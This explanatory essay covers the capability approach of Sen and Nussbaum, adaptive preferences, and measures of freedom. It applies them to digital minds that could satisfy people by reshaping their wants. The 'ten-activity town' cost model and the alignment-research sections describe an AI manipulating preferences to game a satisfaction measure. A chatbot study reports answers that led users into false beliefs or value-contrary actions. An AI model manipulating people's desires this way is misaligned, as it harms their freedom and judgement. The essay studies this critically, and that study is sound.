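# Capability lists as protections of human freedom that do not depend on expressed preferences

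## What are capabilities, and what does a capability list contain?

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be, rather than by how satisfied they feel or how much they own. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, introduced it in a Stanford lecture, *Equality of What?* (1979), and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built on it a list of ten capabilities that every society owes its members. The approach bears on a problem about digital minds, which are minds that run on computers, some of which may become far more capable than any human. Suppose such a mind has to keep people satisfied. It can give them what they want, or it can change their wants until what they already have satisfies them, which may be much easier. If satisfaction is the only measure, both count as success. A list of capabilities looks like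 a better safeguard, because whether a woman is able to leave her house does not depend on how happy she is to stay in.

### Functionings and capabilities

People value being well nourished, being free from avoidable illness, being able to move about. Sen (1988), in *The Concept of Development*, calls such "doings" and "beings" functionings. Owning a bicycle is not a functioning, but cycling is. A functioning need not be strenuous, either: Nussbaum (2011), in *The Central Capabilities*, counts lying peacefully in the grass. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. Her capability set is all the combinations of functionings she could achieve. (Combinations, because opportunities compete. A woman may be able to hold a job, and able to look after her mother, and quite unable to do both.)

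Sen's standard illustration is the difference between fasting and starving. Two people are badly undernourished. One is wealthy and fasts for religious reasons; the other has no food. They have the same functioning with respect to nutrition, but their capabilities differ because the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

The other standard illustration is a person in a wheelchair, who needs more resources than a person who walks to get around equally well. Sen's lecture mentions only a disabled man and his ability to move about, and Nussbaum (2003) later retold the case with a wheelchair in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*. A fact that affects how well someone can turn resources into functionings is called a conversion factor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives five sources of such variation from Sen's later work. The first two are people's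 bodies and their surroundings. Someone with intestinal parasites needs more food, for example, and a cold climate makes heating necessary. The third is public services and community relations, and the fourth is custom, which determines what clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame. The fifth is the family, which may feed its sons better than its daughters.

### Sen's notation

Sen put these ideas into symbols in 1985. *The capabilities approach*, by the economist Schokkaert, presents the symbols, which are easier to follow than they look.

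1. Goods. Person *i* has a bundle of goods, *xᵢ*: some bread, say, and a bicycle.
2. Characteristics. A function *c* turns the goods into their useful properties, *c(xᵢ)*. Bread contains calories and a bicycle offers transport. These properties belong to the goods, so *c* is the same for everybody.
3. Use. A "personal utilization function", *fᵢ*, stands for one way in which this particular person can use those properties.
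4. Functionings. What she then manages to do and be is *bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ))*.

That describes one life. To get at her freedom, let *Fᵢ* be all the ways of using things that are open to her, and let *Xᵢ* be all the bundles of goods she could command. Her capability set is then

*Qᵢ(Xᵢ) = { bᵢ : bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ)), for some fᵢ in Fᵢ and some xᵢ in Xᵢ }.*

*Qᵢ* contains all the functionings that could result from any bundle a person could get and any way she could use it. Personal conversion factors affect *Qᵢ* through *Fᵢ*. Someone without legs can own a bicycle with the same characteristics as anyone else's, but no function in her *Fᵢ* turns it into cycling, even if she finds the bicycle delightful. The person who fasts and the person who starves have the same nutritional entry in *bᵢ* but different sets *Qᵢ*, because no bundle in the starving person's *Xᵢ* contains enough food.

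Sen also offers a way to include the choice in the functioning itself. He uses *x/S* for doing *x* when one could have done anything in the set *S*. Fasting and starving are then different "refined" functionings, and one can tell them apart without comparing sets.

No term in the formula for *Qᵢ* stands for what the person wants. Values enter at a separate step, when somebody attaches a worth *vᵢ(bᵢ)* to the functionings, and Schokkaert reports that Sen keeps this valuation distinct from pleasure and from the fulfilment of desire. So on paper a digital mind that altered a person's desires, and nothing else about her, would leave her capability set exactly as it was. (Ranking two such sets by the freedom they offer is another matter, and there it is much harder to keep preferences out.)

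### Why Sen rejected both utility and resources

Sen begins by asking in what respect people should be equal, a question that egalitarians tend to skip. Some answers are based on utility, meaning pleasure or the fulfilment of desires. Utilitarians try to maximize the sum of everyone's utility. A rival rule, which economists call leximin, gives priority to whoever has the least utility, then in case of a tie to whoever has the second least, and so on. The American philosopher John Rawls instead compared people's holdings of "primary goods", which any rational person presumably wants: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. His Difference Principle allows inequalities in these goods only where they benefit the worst off.

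Sen applies all of these to the case of a disabled man who, from any given income, gets half the utility that his neighbour, a "pleasure-wizard", would get. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 units of income to divide, the neighbour's utility is the square root of his income, and the disabled man's is half the square root of his. The utilitarian total is largest when the neighbour gets 80 and the disabled man 20, because the neighbour gets more utility from the same income. The disabled man is then worse off through both his disability and his lower income. Leximin reverses the shares, giving the disabled man 80 and his neighbour 20, which makes their utilities equal. The Difference Principle splits the money evenly, because a disability is not a shortage of primary goods.

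At this point leximin looks like the humane choice, though it ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above 10 and 1 just as it ranks them above 4 and 1, and it lets one worst-off person outweigh a billion others. Sen then changes one detail by supposing that the disabled man has a jolly disposition, or has low aspirations and his heart leaps up at a rainbow, or expects his reward in the afterlife. If, in the invented numbers, good cheer adds about 3.5 units to his utility whatever his income, an even split makes him exactly as happy as his neighbour, and leximin gives him nothing extra.

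| Rule | Disabled man's share of 100 | His share if he is cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total utility | 20 | 20 |
| Leximin on utility | 80 | 50 |
| Difference Principle on primary goods | 50 | 50 |

Sen considers a man who cannot get about. The obvious grounds for helping him do not apply, because extra money gives him little utility, his total utility is not low, and he has the same goods as other people. Anyone who thinks he has a claim to help must therefore base it on his inability to do something basic. Sen proposes "basic capabilities" as the missing measure, and names the ability to move about, to meet one's nutritional needs, to have clothes and shelter, and to take part in the social life of the community.

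Sen argues that Rawls's measure involves "fetishism" because it treats goods as if they were themselves the advantage, when the advantage lies in what goods do for people. He says utility does concern what goods do for people, but captures only their "mental reaction". Rawls had defended leaving out severe disability on the ground that hard cases arouse pity and distract moral judgement. Sen answers that hard cases exist, and that the problem extends beyond them because needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size.

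National figures partly support the same conclusion. According to Sen, South Africa had a national product of $2,340 a head and a life expectancy of 54 years in 1984, while China's figures were $310 and 69 years. Sen attributes part of such gaps to the unequal distribution of income, so the comparison is better evidence against judging a country by its average income than against judging a person by their own income.

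In the lecture, Sen claims less than later admirers sometimes suppose. He considers happiness relevant to how well a person is doing, and criticises Rawls for a framework that makes it irrelevant. He grants that how capabilities are weighed against each other will depend on a society's conventions. He also says that his case against the other measures stands even if nobody accepts capabilities in their place.

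The cheerful man in the example may simply have been born cheerful. Sen went on to write about people whose hardships have shaped what they want. An expressed preference is what a person says she wants or shows she wants by choosing. An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to restricted options or poor conditions. For example, someone ill-fed and unsheltered may have learned "to take pleasure in small mercies", as Schokkaert quotes Sen. Sen and Nussbaum both deny that either kind of preference is an adequate basis for judging what a society owes people.

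### Nussbaum's ten central capabilities

Sen's lecture gave a handful of examples. Nussbaum wanted something that could stand behind a constitution, and for that examples will not do. She starts from the dignity of the human being, asks what a life worthy of that dignity requires, and arrives at ten central capabilities. In the version of 2003 they are, in brief:

1. **Life.** Being able to live out a human life of normal length.
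2. **Bodily health.** Being able to have good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity.** Being able to move about freely, safe from assault (domestic and sexual violence included), with opportunities for sexual satisfaction and choice about having children.
4. **Senses, imagination and thought.** Being able to perceive, imagine and reason in a way that education has cultivated, under guarantees of free expression and religious exercise; being able to enjoy things and to avoid pain that does no good.
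5. **Emotions.** Being able to love, to grieve, to feel gratitude and justified anger, without fear and anxiety blighting one's emotional development.
6. **Practical reason.** Being able to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on the planning of one's own life.
7. **Affiliation.** Being able to live with others and imagine their situation; also, having the social bases of self-respect, which requires protection against humiliation and discrimination.
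8. **Other species.** Being able to live with concern for animals, plants and the natural world.
9. **Play.** Being able to laugh, play and enjoy recreation.
10. **Control over one's environment.** Politically, being able to take an effective part in the choices that govern one's life. Materially, being able to hold property and seek work on equal terms with others, with freedom from unwarranted search and seizure.

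Nussbaum calls the list open-ended and expects to revise it. She keeps the entries abstract so that each country can fill them in to suit its history. For example, a free speech law that is right for Germany might be too restrictive for the United States.

Nussbaum argues that two of the ten capabilities, practical reason and affiliation, run through all the others. If people are well fed but have no power to reason and plan about their own health and nutrition, someone is looking after them "the way we take care of infants", and their situation does not fully match their dignity. This matters for life alongside digital minds, since a capable and attentive one might find it easy to keep people fed, housed and healthy in this way.

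### The threshold, and three kinds of capability

Each capability on the list has a threshold. If a person falls below it, society is denying her something it owes her as a matter of justice. Nussbaum wants the threshold to be ample, but it is still a minimum, and she does not commit to a way of distributing anything above it. A just society must get everyone over all ten thresholds, though that may not be enough to make it just.

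For some items the threshold is equality. Giving women half as many votes as men would insult them, however many votes they had. For housing, it may be enough that everyone has a decent home. Each nation sets the exact thresholds through its constitution, courts and legislature, and Nussbaum advises choosing levels that are hard to reach but not utopian. She does not settle whether poor countries should have the same thresholds as rich ones. Lower thresholds for poor countries seem disrespectful to people who happened to be born there. Uniform thresholds would require transfers from rich countries and might also be dictatorial.

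Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability. *Basic capabilities* are the innate faculties that make later training possible. (Sen used the same phrase in 1979 for a different idea, the ability to do certain basic things.) *Internal capabilities* are developed abilities, such as being able to read or to reason critically. *Combined capabilities* are internal capabilities together with the outside conditions that allow their exercise, and these are what a society has to secure up to the threshold. Nussbaum's running example is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat with an abusive husband. Her skill at sewing, the political skill she has learned and her new self-confidence are internal capabilities. Her combined capabilities are all the opportunities for choice and action that she has, given those abilities and her political, social and economic situation.

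Many governments educate people well enough to argue about politics but punish them for doing it. Nussbaum says some Indian states do the reverse. They let anyone take part in politics but are terrible at providing the schooling and health care people need to do so. She admits that the line between internal and combined capabilities is not sharp, since people mostly acquire an ability by using it and can lose it if they never get the chance. The target is the same for everyone, and people who need more help to reach it get more, so the discussion of innate faculties is not an argument for rewarding talent.

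The distinction also qualifies what the notation seemed to imply about digital minds. Changing what a person desires need not affect her capabilities. But a combined capability includes an internal one, so if a digital mind let her ability to reason critically wither, she would lose the combined capability of practical reason even if every law and ballot box remained in place. It therefore matters a good deal whether anyone can reshape a person's wants on a large scale without damaging her judgement.

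### Why the goal is capability and not functioning

Nussbaum holds that a government should not make people live healthily, however important health is. She sees a "huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting the capability for health, because only the second respects the way a person chooses to live. Her best-known example is the Amish, an American religious community whose members believe it is wrong to take part in political life. Compulsory voting would violate their convictions, but Nussbaum points out that they can endorse citizens' right to vote. Similarly, someone can support the free exercise of religion and still be appalled if the state forced everyone to attend church.

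The rule has exceptions. Children have to go to school, because adult capabilities depend on it. Nussbaum also does not think a government should make respectful treatment optional. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, which they can pay back to be treated with respect. Anyone who keeps the penny is humiliated. She thinks this would be intolerable even if everyone chose freely, so the state must provide the functioning itself. Some who use the approach would go further, such as the philosopher Richard Arneson, who defends policies that push people into healthy habits. Nussbaum and Sen both reject this position because they value choice.

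### How Sen's framework differs from the list

Sen has never adopted the list or drawn up one of his own. He does not use a threshold, and dignity is not central to his theory, although he acknowledges its importance. He thinks capability is the right basis for comparing how well people live, but he leaves open which capabilities matter most. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he believes the people concerned must decide this themselves, through public reasoning and democratic procedures.

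Sen does not expect people to agree on everything, but he thinks they can still agree on a lot. Suppose that four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four rank one unit of literacy with two of health above two of literacy with one of health, because they all value literacy less than health. Sen calls this kind of result a partial ordering, which settles some comparisons and leaves others open. It settles more of them as people's valuations get closer.

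Nussbaum thinks that a theory of justice needs more definite content than this, because freedoms conflict and not all of them are worth protecting. She considers a motorcyclist's freedom to ride without a helmet trivial, and an industry's freedom to pollute bad past a certain point. Sen is more ambitious in another respect. He thinks capabilities could support an assessment of the whole quality of life in a country, whereas Nussbaum confines her list to basic political entitlements and leaves people to decide what else makes their lives good. Their views on particular cases are often close. Sen clearly treats health and education as central, and Nussbaum says that either she or Sen could have told Vasanti's story and picked out the same features.

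## Why should protections not depend on what people say they want?

Vasanti, the woman from Gujarat, put up with her husband's violence for years. Nussbaum reports in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and had no idea that it violated her rights. Nussbaum holds that society owed Vasanti protection anyway.

There are two different ways to defend that view, one based on welfare and the other on freedom. Sen, Nussbaum and the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster argue that deprived people can learn to ask for less without becoming better off. The Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin and, after him, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argue that closing off a person's options makes her less free, even if somebody has arranged for her not to mind. The two arguments have different weaknesses, so someone who rejects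 one can still accept the other.

### Learning to want less

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster used the story to criticize utilitarianism in *Sour Grapes* (1983). If the fox does not want the grapes, he loses no utility when they are kept from him. But he stopped wanting them because he could not have them. Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just arrangement when the arrangement may have produced those wants.

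Elster distinguishes adaptation from processes that resemble it. Adaptation happens without a person's awareness, usually by making her think less of whatever she cannot have. A Stoic who trains himself to want only what is within reach is shaping his character deliberately. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and now prefers the country has learned from experience, and she will not change her mind just because the trains to the city stop running. Elster also denies that the rich must have caused the resignation of the poor, even if they benefit from it. A digital mind that removed people's wishes on purpose would be a manipulator, so the fox who decides the grapes are sour is not an exact model for it. The objection still applies, because in both cases satisfaction rises while nothing else in the person's situation improves.

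Sen cites a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen does not believe that the widows were so much healthier, and he takes the answers as evidence that women had grown used to poor health. Some may instead have been unwilling to complain to a stranger, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the figures. Under either explanation, a government that relied on the answers to allocate medical care would have given priority to the widowers.

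Nussbaum's other cases come from southern India. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her life. Men at the kiln earned more and could move up to skilled work, but she did not protest, because she thought that was how things were and would stay. Nussbaum also met women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had been badly undernourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had felt no anger about this until a government programme reached them, because they knew of no other way to live. By the time Nussbaum visited, they were demanding clean water, electricity and a health worker.

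The philosopher Harriet Baber argued in 2007 that people who settle for a bad option may still prefer a better one, so a theory based on preferences can explain why they are badly off. Jayamma, for example, would presumably have taken equal pay if anyone had offered it, but she saw no point in asking. Nussbaum's cases therefore count strongly against relying on expressed preferences, but much less against relying on what people would choose if they had the chance.

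It is also hard to tell, on the welfare argument, which adjustments are bad. A man of forty who no longer hopes to play football for his country has adapted to restricted options, but nobody thinks he needs help. Many disabled people rate their lives highly and resent being told that their contentment is a symptom. To distinguish these people from Jayamma, we need an idea of what a person ought to be able to do, which the list was supposed to provide. If we need the list to tell which adaptive preferences are objectionable, then adaptive preferences cannot be the whole case for the list.

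Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, accepts much of this. She says that any defence of universal norms has to treat some objects of desire as more central than others, and that her own list contains items many women have not wanted for themselves. Making capability the goal and leaving functioning to choice reduces the paternalism "to some extent", but she adds that the list relies on a demanding idea of choice, which involves critical reasoning that many people do not engage in. So the evidence about adaptation is a good reason to distrust reported satisfaction, but it does not show what should replace it.

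### Berlin and Pettit on giving up desires

In the first version of his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Berlin described freedom as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. He withdrew this definition in 1969 because it implied that a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to stop wanting what he withheld. Berlin concluded that a person's freedom depends on which doors are open to her, including doors she doesn't want to go through. He had already compared giving up a desire to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off in the original lecture.

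Pettit gave the point a tighter form in 2011. Suppose there are two doors, A and B, and someone has locked B.

1. On the view that Pettit traces to Thomas Hobbes, you are free in this choice as long as nothing stops you from taking the option you prefer.
2. You prefer B, so you are not free.
3. You talk yourself into preferring A. The lock is still on B, but by the standard in step 1 you are now free.
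4. Nobody can free herself merely by adapting to a constraint.
5. So the standard in step 1 is wrong, and freedom to choose between A and B requires both doors to be open, whichever you prefer.

(Pettit goes on to argue that it is not enough for the doors to be open if that depends on a doorkeeper's goodwill, which is a separate matter.)

The argument depends on step 4, which not everyone accepts. Epictetus, a Stoic who had been a slave, taught that a person becomes free by wanting only what is in his own power. Calling this absurd assumes that the Stoic is wrong without showing why. But the Stoic changes his own desires, and his position is much harder to defend when someone else changes them. A jailer who drugs a prisoner until he loves his cell has not released him. So the argument is stronger against a digital mind shaping people's preferences than against the self-adaptation that Pettit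 describes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* gives a harder case for Berlin. A driver can take any road she likes without anyone stopping her, but she is addicted to cigarettes and is racing to the tobacconist, controlled by a craving she would rather be rid of. She would seem freer without it. Berlin called the absence of obstacles and interference negative liberty, and control over one's own life positive liberty. Losing the craving would not increase her negative liberty, because every road was already open, but it would greatly increase her positive liberty.

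The capability approach can explain why curing the driver's craving for cigarettes makes her freer, without conceding that people become freer by wanting less. If the craving is so strong that she cannot take any other road, she lacks an internal capability, and curing her restores it. She can still buy cigarettes afterwards. The residents of Berlin's tyranny recover no ability when their wishes disappear, and the same options remain closed to them.

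This argument needs fewer assumptions than the argument from welfare. It does not depend on showing that the contented prisoner is secretly miserable or that his preferences are deformed. But it does not show that his freedom matters more than his happiness, or which options are worth keeping open. Whether anyone can compare sets of options without asking what people want is a further problem. The argument also does not protect people's wants themselves. If a digital mind removed someone's wish to travel but left every border open, she would be no less free.

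### What it costs to satisfy people

Why would a digital mind close the borders as well? Suppose that one looks after a town whose residents want to be able to do ten things, such as swimming and holding public meetings. Keeping each activity open costs 10 units. Removing the wish for one costs 1. If the mind keeps *k* activities open and removes the other wishes, the cost is

*10k + (10 − k) = 10 + 9k.*

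| Activities kept open | Wishes removed | Cost | Unsatisfied wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 64 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 28 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Providing all ten activities costs 100 units. Providing only two and removing the residents' wishes for the other eight costs 28. The residents are just as satisfied, so the two towns score the same on a measure of satisfaction, even though people in the second town have only two activities available to them. A mind trying to satisfy people at the lowest cost would choose the second town. Unless something stopped it, it would remove the last two wishes as well, because each removal saves another 9 units.

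The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how the cost of changing people's minds protects them under such a measure. If removing a wish cost 11 units, the cheapest plan would be to provide all ten activities. Governments and advertisers have always tried to change what people want, and this has mostly been expensive and unreliable, but a digital mind might be a lot better at it.

Now suppose that six of the ten activities are on a list, and the mind has to keep them open whatever anybody wants. Removing the wish for a listed activity still takes 1 unit but no longer saves 10, so the mind has no reason to do it. It still has a reason to remove the other four wishes, so the plan that uses the fewest units takes 64, with 60 for keeping the listed activities open and 4 for removing those wishes.

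This is the practical case for a list, but it assumes that an activity takes the same resources whether or not anybody does it, which is often false. If 4 of the 10 units for swimming go to lifeguards and hot water, an empty pool doesn't need those 4. The mind can keep the pool open, as the list requires, and still save them by using 1 unit to make everyone indifferent to swimming. So a list weakens the incentive to shape wants but does not remove it. That is one reason to care whether the list also includes practical reason, and whether anyone can enforce the list.

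### Repairing preferences, and how AI research met the same problem

Preference theorists do not have to count everything a person wants. They can count only the preferences she would have if she were well informed, those she held before anyone tampered with her, or those she has about her own preferences. AI researchers have considered versions of all three, because most methods of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, work by learning what people prefer and then training a system to deliver it.

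In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) objects to AI systems that follow the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. He argues that people want things that harm them, that they want to control or hurt others, and that their preferences adapt to their circumstances, quoting Sen on the last point. An AI system that responded to adapted preferences would reproduce the discrimination that shaped them.

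A system that follows **informed preferences** does what a person would want if she were rational and had the relevant information. This handles the case of the women of Andhra Pradesh, whose demands changed when they learned that other people had clean water. It also handles the fox's case, if he was mistaken about the grapes. In the fable he changes his belief about how they taste, and he may like sweet grapes as much as ever. But Gabriel points out, following David Hume, that someone with full information and sound reasoning can still have any aim, including harming herself. Lacking a wish also need not be a mistake that information can correct. A resident of the ten-activity town could know exactly what the mind had done to her, reason without error, and still have no wish to hold a meeting.

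Gabriel therefore considers aligning AI with people's objective interests, and names capabilities as one way of measuring them. He sees advantages in this approach because people disagree less about the core of well-being than about what it is rational to want, and because a system that tracked interests would not help people harm themselves. But the approach would not settle whose interests count or how to weigh one person's interests against another's. He ends by looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair.

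**Preferences fixed at an earlier date.** If the trouble is that a system can change what people want, one could have it serve the wants they had before it arrived. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what follows. Let *θₜ* be the person's state of mind at step *t*, and let *R(θ, t)* be how someone in state *θ* rates what happens at that step. Over *H* steps, numbered from 0 to *H* − 1, a system could maximize any of these totals:

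- Real-time: *R(θ₀, 0) + R(θ₁, 1) + R(θ₂, 2) + …*, in which each moment counts as the person rates it then.
- Initial: *R(θ₀, 0) + R(θ₀, 1) + R(θ₀, 2) + …*, in which the original preferences judge everything.
- Final: *R(θ_H, 0) + R(θ_H, 1) + R(θ_H, 2) + …*, in which the preferences that the person ends up with judge everything.

In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. He rates the first one −100 and each later one +100, because by then he likes them. Over three steps, the real-time total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes this total has an incentive to convert him. A system that maximizes the final total has an incentive to convert him even over a single step, because the converted Bob approves of everything that happened.

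Using Bob's initial preferences solves this if he starts out sceptical. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will draw him back if he begins to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A system that serves a person's initial preferences may also still change them. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him to become a poet, and keeps him one even after the life has made him hate it.

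Using the preferences people held at an earlier date may not help those who are deprived. Jayamma, for example, had probably already adapted to her deprivation by the age of twenty. Children born after digital minds arrive would never have had preferences unaffected by them.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives altogether. The most cautious permits a policy *π* only if every state of mind that the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

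*EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every θ.*

(*EU_θ* is the expected total of the ratings that someone in state *θ* gives.) In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Another of the eight treats one set of preferences as correct and judges everything by it. This one is the closest to a capability list, and Carroll and colleagues don't object to it if someone chooses that set well, which they think is hard. They found that each of the eight either encouraged influence that people would object to or was too cautious to be much use.

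They also proved a result for simple cases with two possible states of mind and an irreversible change. If the average rating a system can achieve after changing the person is higher than the best it can achieve without changing her, then over a long enough period the real-time objective favours changing her. This bears on the ten-activity town because removing the wish for a swimming pool is a one-time expense, while a pool costs money every year.

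**Preferences about one's own preferences.** The smoker wants a cigarette and wants not to want it. If her second preference takes priority over the first, curing her differs from tampering with the residents of the town, who never asked to lose interest in public meetings. This is probably the best of the repairs. It allows for education and therapy, which change what people want, often at their own request.

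AI research has also often assumed that preferences adequately represent human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges this assumption. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences misses those reasons and values. It also argues that when a person's preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what alignment with her even means. The paper instead proposes holding each AI system to standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake would negotiate these standards.

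Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, instead tried to govern the changes themselves. They start from the claim that preferences come in layers, from passing urges through goals and commitments to deep values, and that people form all of these partly through interaction with technology. They argue that a system that aims only to satisfy expressed preferences doesn't distinguish between respecting people and getting them to comply by changing what they want. The 28-unit plan has this problem. Their evidence includes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which altering the posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. This shows that a platform can affect a population's mood, which is a much weaker power than being able to delete a wish.

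One proposal is that a system should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being subject to five constraints, called meta-preferences. The mind that removes eight wishes is a useful test of these constraints.

- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's layers of preference. Someone with two wishes may well have less conflict than someone with ten. The plan fails only if the mind removes a resident's wish to attend meetings and leaves her deeper commitment to public life in place.
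- *Reflective endorsement* asks whether the person, looking back from the end of the period, would rather things had gone differently. The residents would look back with the preferences the mind had given them, and would probably be quite pleased.
- *Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences should not be expected to grow. The mind need not tell a single lie.
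- *Bounded influence* compares how her preferences develop with how they would have developed under some baseline policy, and limits both the total difference and the difference at any one step. This does block the plan, if the limits are tight and the baseline is a good one.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* tells the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This is close in spirit to the capability approach, but the protection is conditional. Once the mind has finished, it can be very sure what the residents want.

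So most of the protection comes from a limit on influence, and very little from asking people what they endorse. A capable enough mind could also change what a person prefers about her own preferences, and the same is true of any further level of preferences. Kanwal and Tran do not claim to have solved this. They ran no experiments, left the size of the limits and the choice of baseline open, and admit that a baseline of no intervention serves people badly if discrimination or addiction has already shaped their wants. Their estimate of well-being also includes objective aspects of flourishing, so their system does not rest on preferences alone.

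### What chatbot users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people do not reliably dislike being steered, which makes protections that don't depend on their stated wishes more pressing. The study covers 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain both worked. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over her moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it take decisions or actions that ought to reflect her own values. On a test set, over 95 per cent of the second model's grades were within one level of a human's.

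Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues point out that even at 0.076 per cent, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false belief.

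The users asked whether they had been wrong, whether a partner was manipulative, and exactly what to write to him, then accepted the answers, typically without anyone forcing anything on them. Some sent the messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The ratings come from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, which users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. When there were signs that the harm had actually occurred, approval was well below average if users had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its judgements against their own values, but above average if they had come to believe something false. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because the signs in the first two cases often include regret, while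 people who have adopted a false belief may not know that anything is wrong. This is an example of the welfare argument, since people's satisfaction reflects the harms they notice.

If developers train chatbots on such ratings, they might reward the wrong behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a standard preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model's scores to select among them. This did not make disempowering answers much more or less frequent. The scores therefore did not reflect users' apparent preference for such answers, but they did not correct for it either.

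These results are limited. They come from one company's chatbot, and because they cover only single conversations, they cannot show whether anyone's wants changed over months. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The users who leave ratings may be unusual, and a person in distress might be grateful for any definite reply. The study does show that user approval is a poor way to tell whether something is wrong.

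Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered when her beliefs are inaccurate, or when her judgements or actions depart from her own values, so their study does not measure capabilities either. They say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation. A resident of the town with two activities left would not be disempowered by this definition if she understood her position and lived by her values. Finding out what she had lost would require looking at what she could still do.

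## Can freedom be measured without asking what people want?

If a digital mind closes the swimming pool in the ten-activity town and changes nothing else, the residents can do less than before. This is clear without asking them what they want, because they have lost one activity and gained none. But if the mind also opens a library, someone has to weigh swimming against reading to say whether the residents are more or less free. The obvious way is to ask them which they prefer, but a mind that can change their preferences can change the answer.

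### Counting options

Some economists have tried to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer without mentioning preferences at all. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such a ranking. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, a survey of the field, states them in symbols. In words, they are:

1. Indifference between no-choice situations. If one person can only do *x* and another can only do *y*, they are equally free.
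2. Strict monotonicity. Someone who can do *x* or *y* is freer than someone who can only do *x*.
3. Independence. Take two sets of options, *A* and *B*, and an option *z* that is in neither. *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B* exactly when *A* with *z* added offers at least as much as *B* with *z* added.

Each of these sounds harmless. But if the ranking is also transitive (when *A* ties with *B* and *B* ties with *C*, *A* ties with *C*), only one ranking satisfies them all. *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B* if and only if it contains at least as many options:

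*A ≽ B if and only if #A ≥ #B.*

To see why, compare a woman who can swim or read with one who can dance or cook.

- By the first axiom, {swim} ties with {dance}. Add reading to both, and by independence {swim, read} ties with {dance, read}.
- By the first axiom again, {read} ties with {cook}. Add dancing to both, and {dance, read} ties with {dance, cook}.
- So, by transitivity, {swim, read} ties with {dance, cook}.

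The options in a set of any size can be swapped one at a time in this way, so any two sets of the same size tie. The second axiom then puts {swim, read} above {swim}, and adding the same further options to both sets keeps the larger one ahead, whatever the activities are.

Pattanaik and Xu call counting options a "naive principle", and their theorem is probably most useful as a diagnosis, since anyone who dislikes the result must give up one of the axioms. But the principle is attractive for people living with digital minds, because removing a person's wish to swim doesn't change the number of things she can do. That number is easy to inflate, however. A mind could close the hall where residents hold their meetings, add two new flavours of crisps to the shops, and report a gain in freedom because the number of options had risen.

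Sen objected that three bad options give a person less freedom than three good ones. Someone who must choose between three diseases, for example, is less free than someone who can choose between three careers. He therefore rejected the first axiom. Ostapiuk writes in *Libertarian paternalism and the capability approach* (2024) that, for Sen, more options do not necessarily mean more freedom.

One could reply that the two people have the same amount of freedom, but that one person's freedom is worth less. Ryan draws this distinction between the extent of freedom and its value. The philosopher Ian Carter, who thinks that freedom has value whatever the options are, is particularly interested in measuring its extent. The reply preserves the theorem, but the extent of freedom then seems an odd thing for a society to guarantee.

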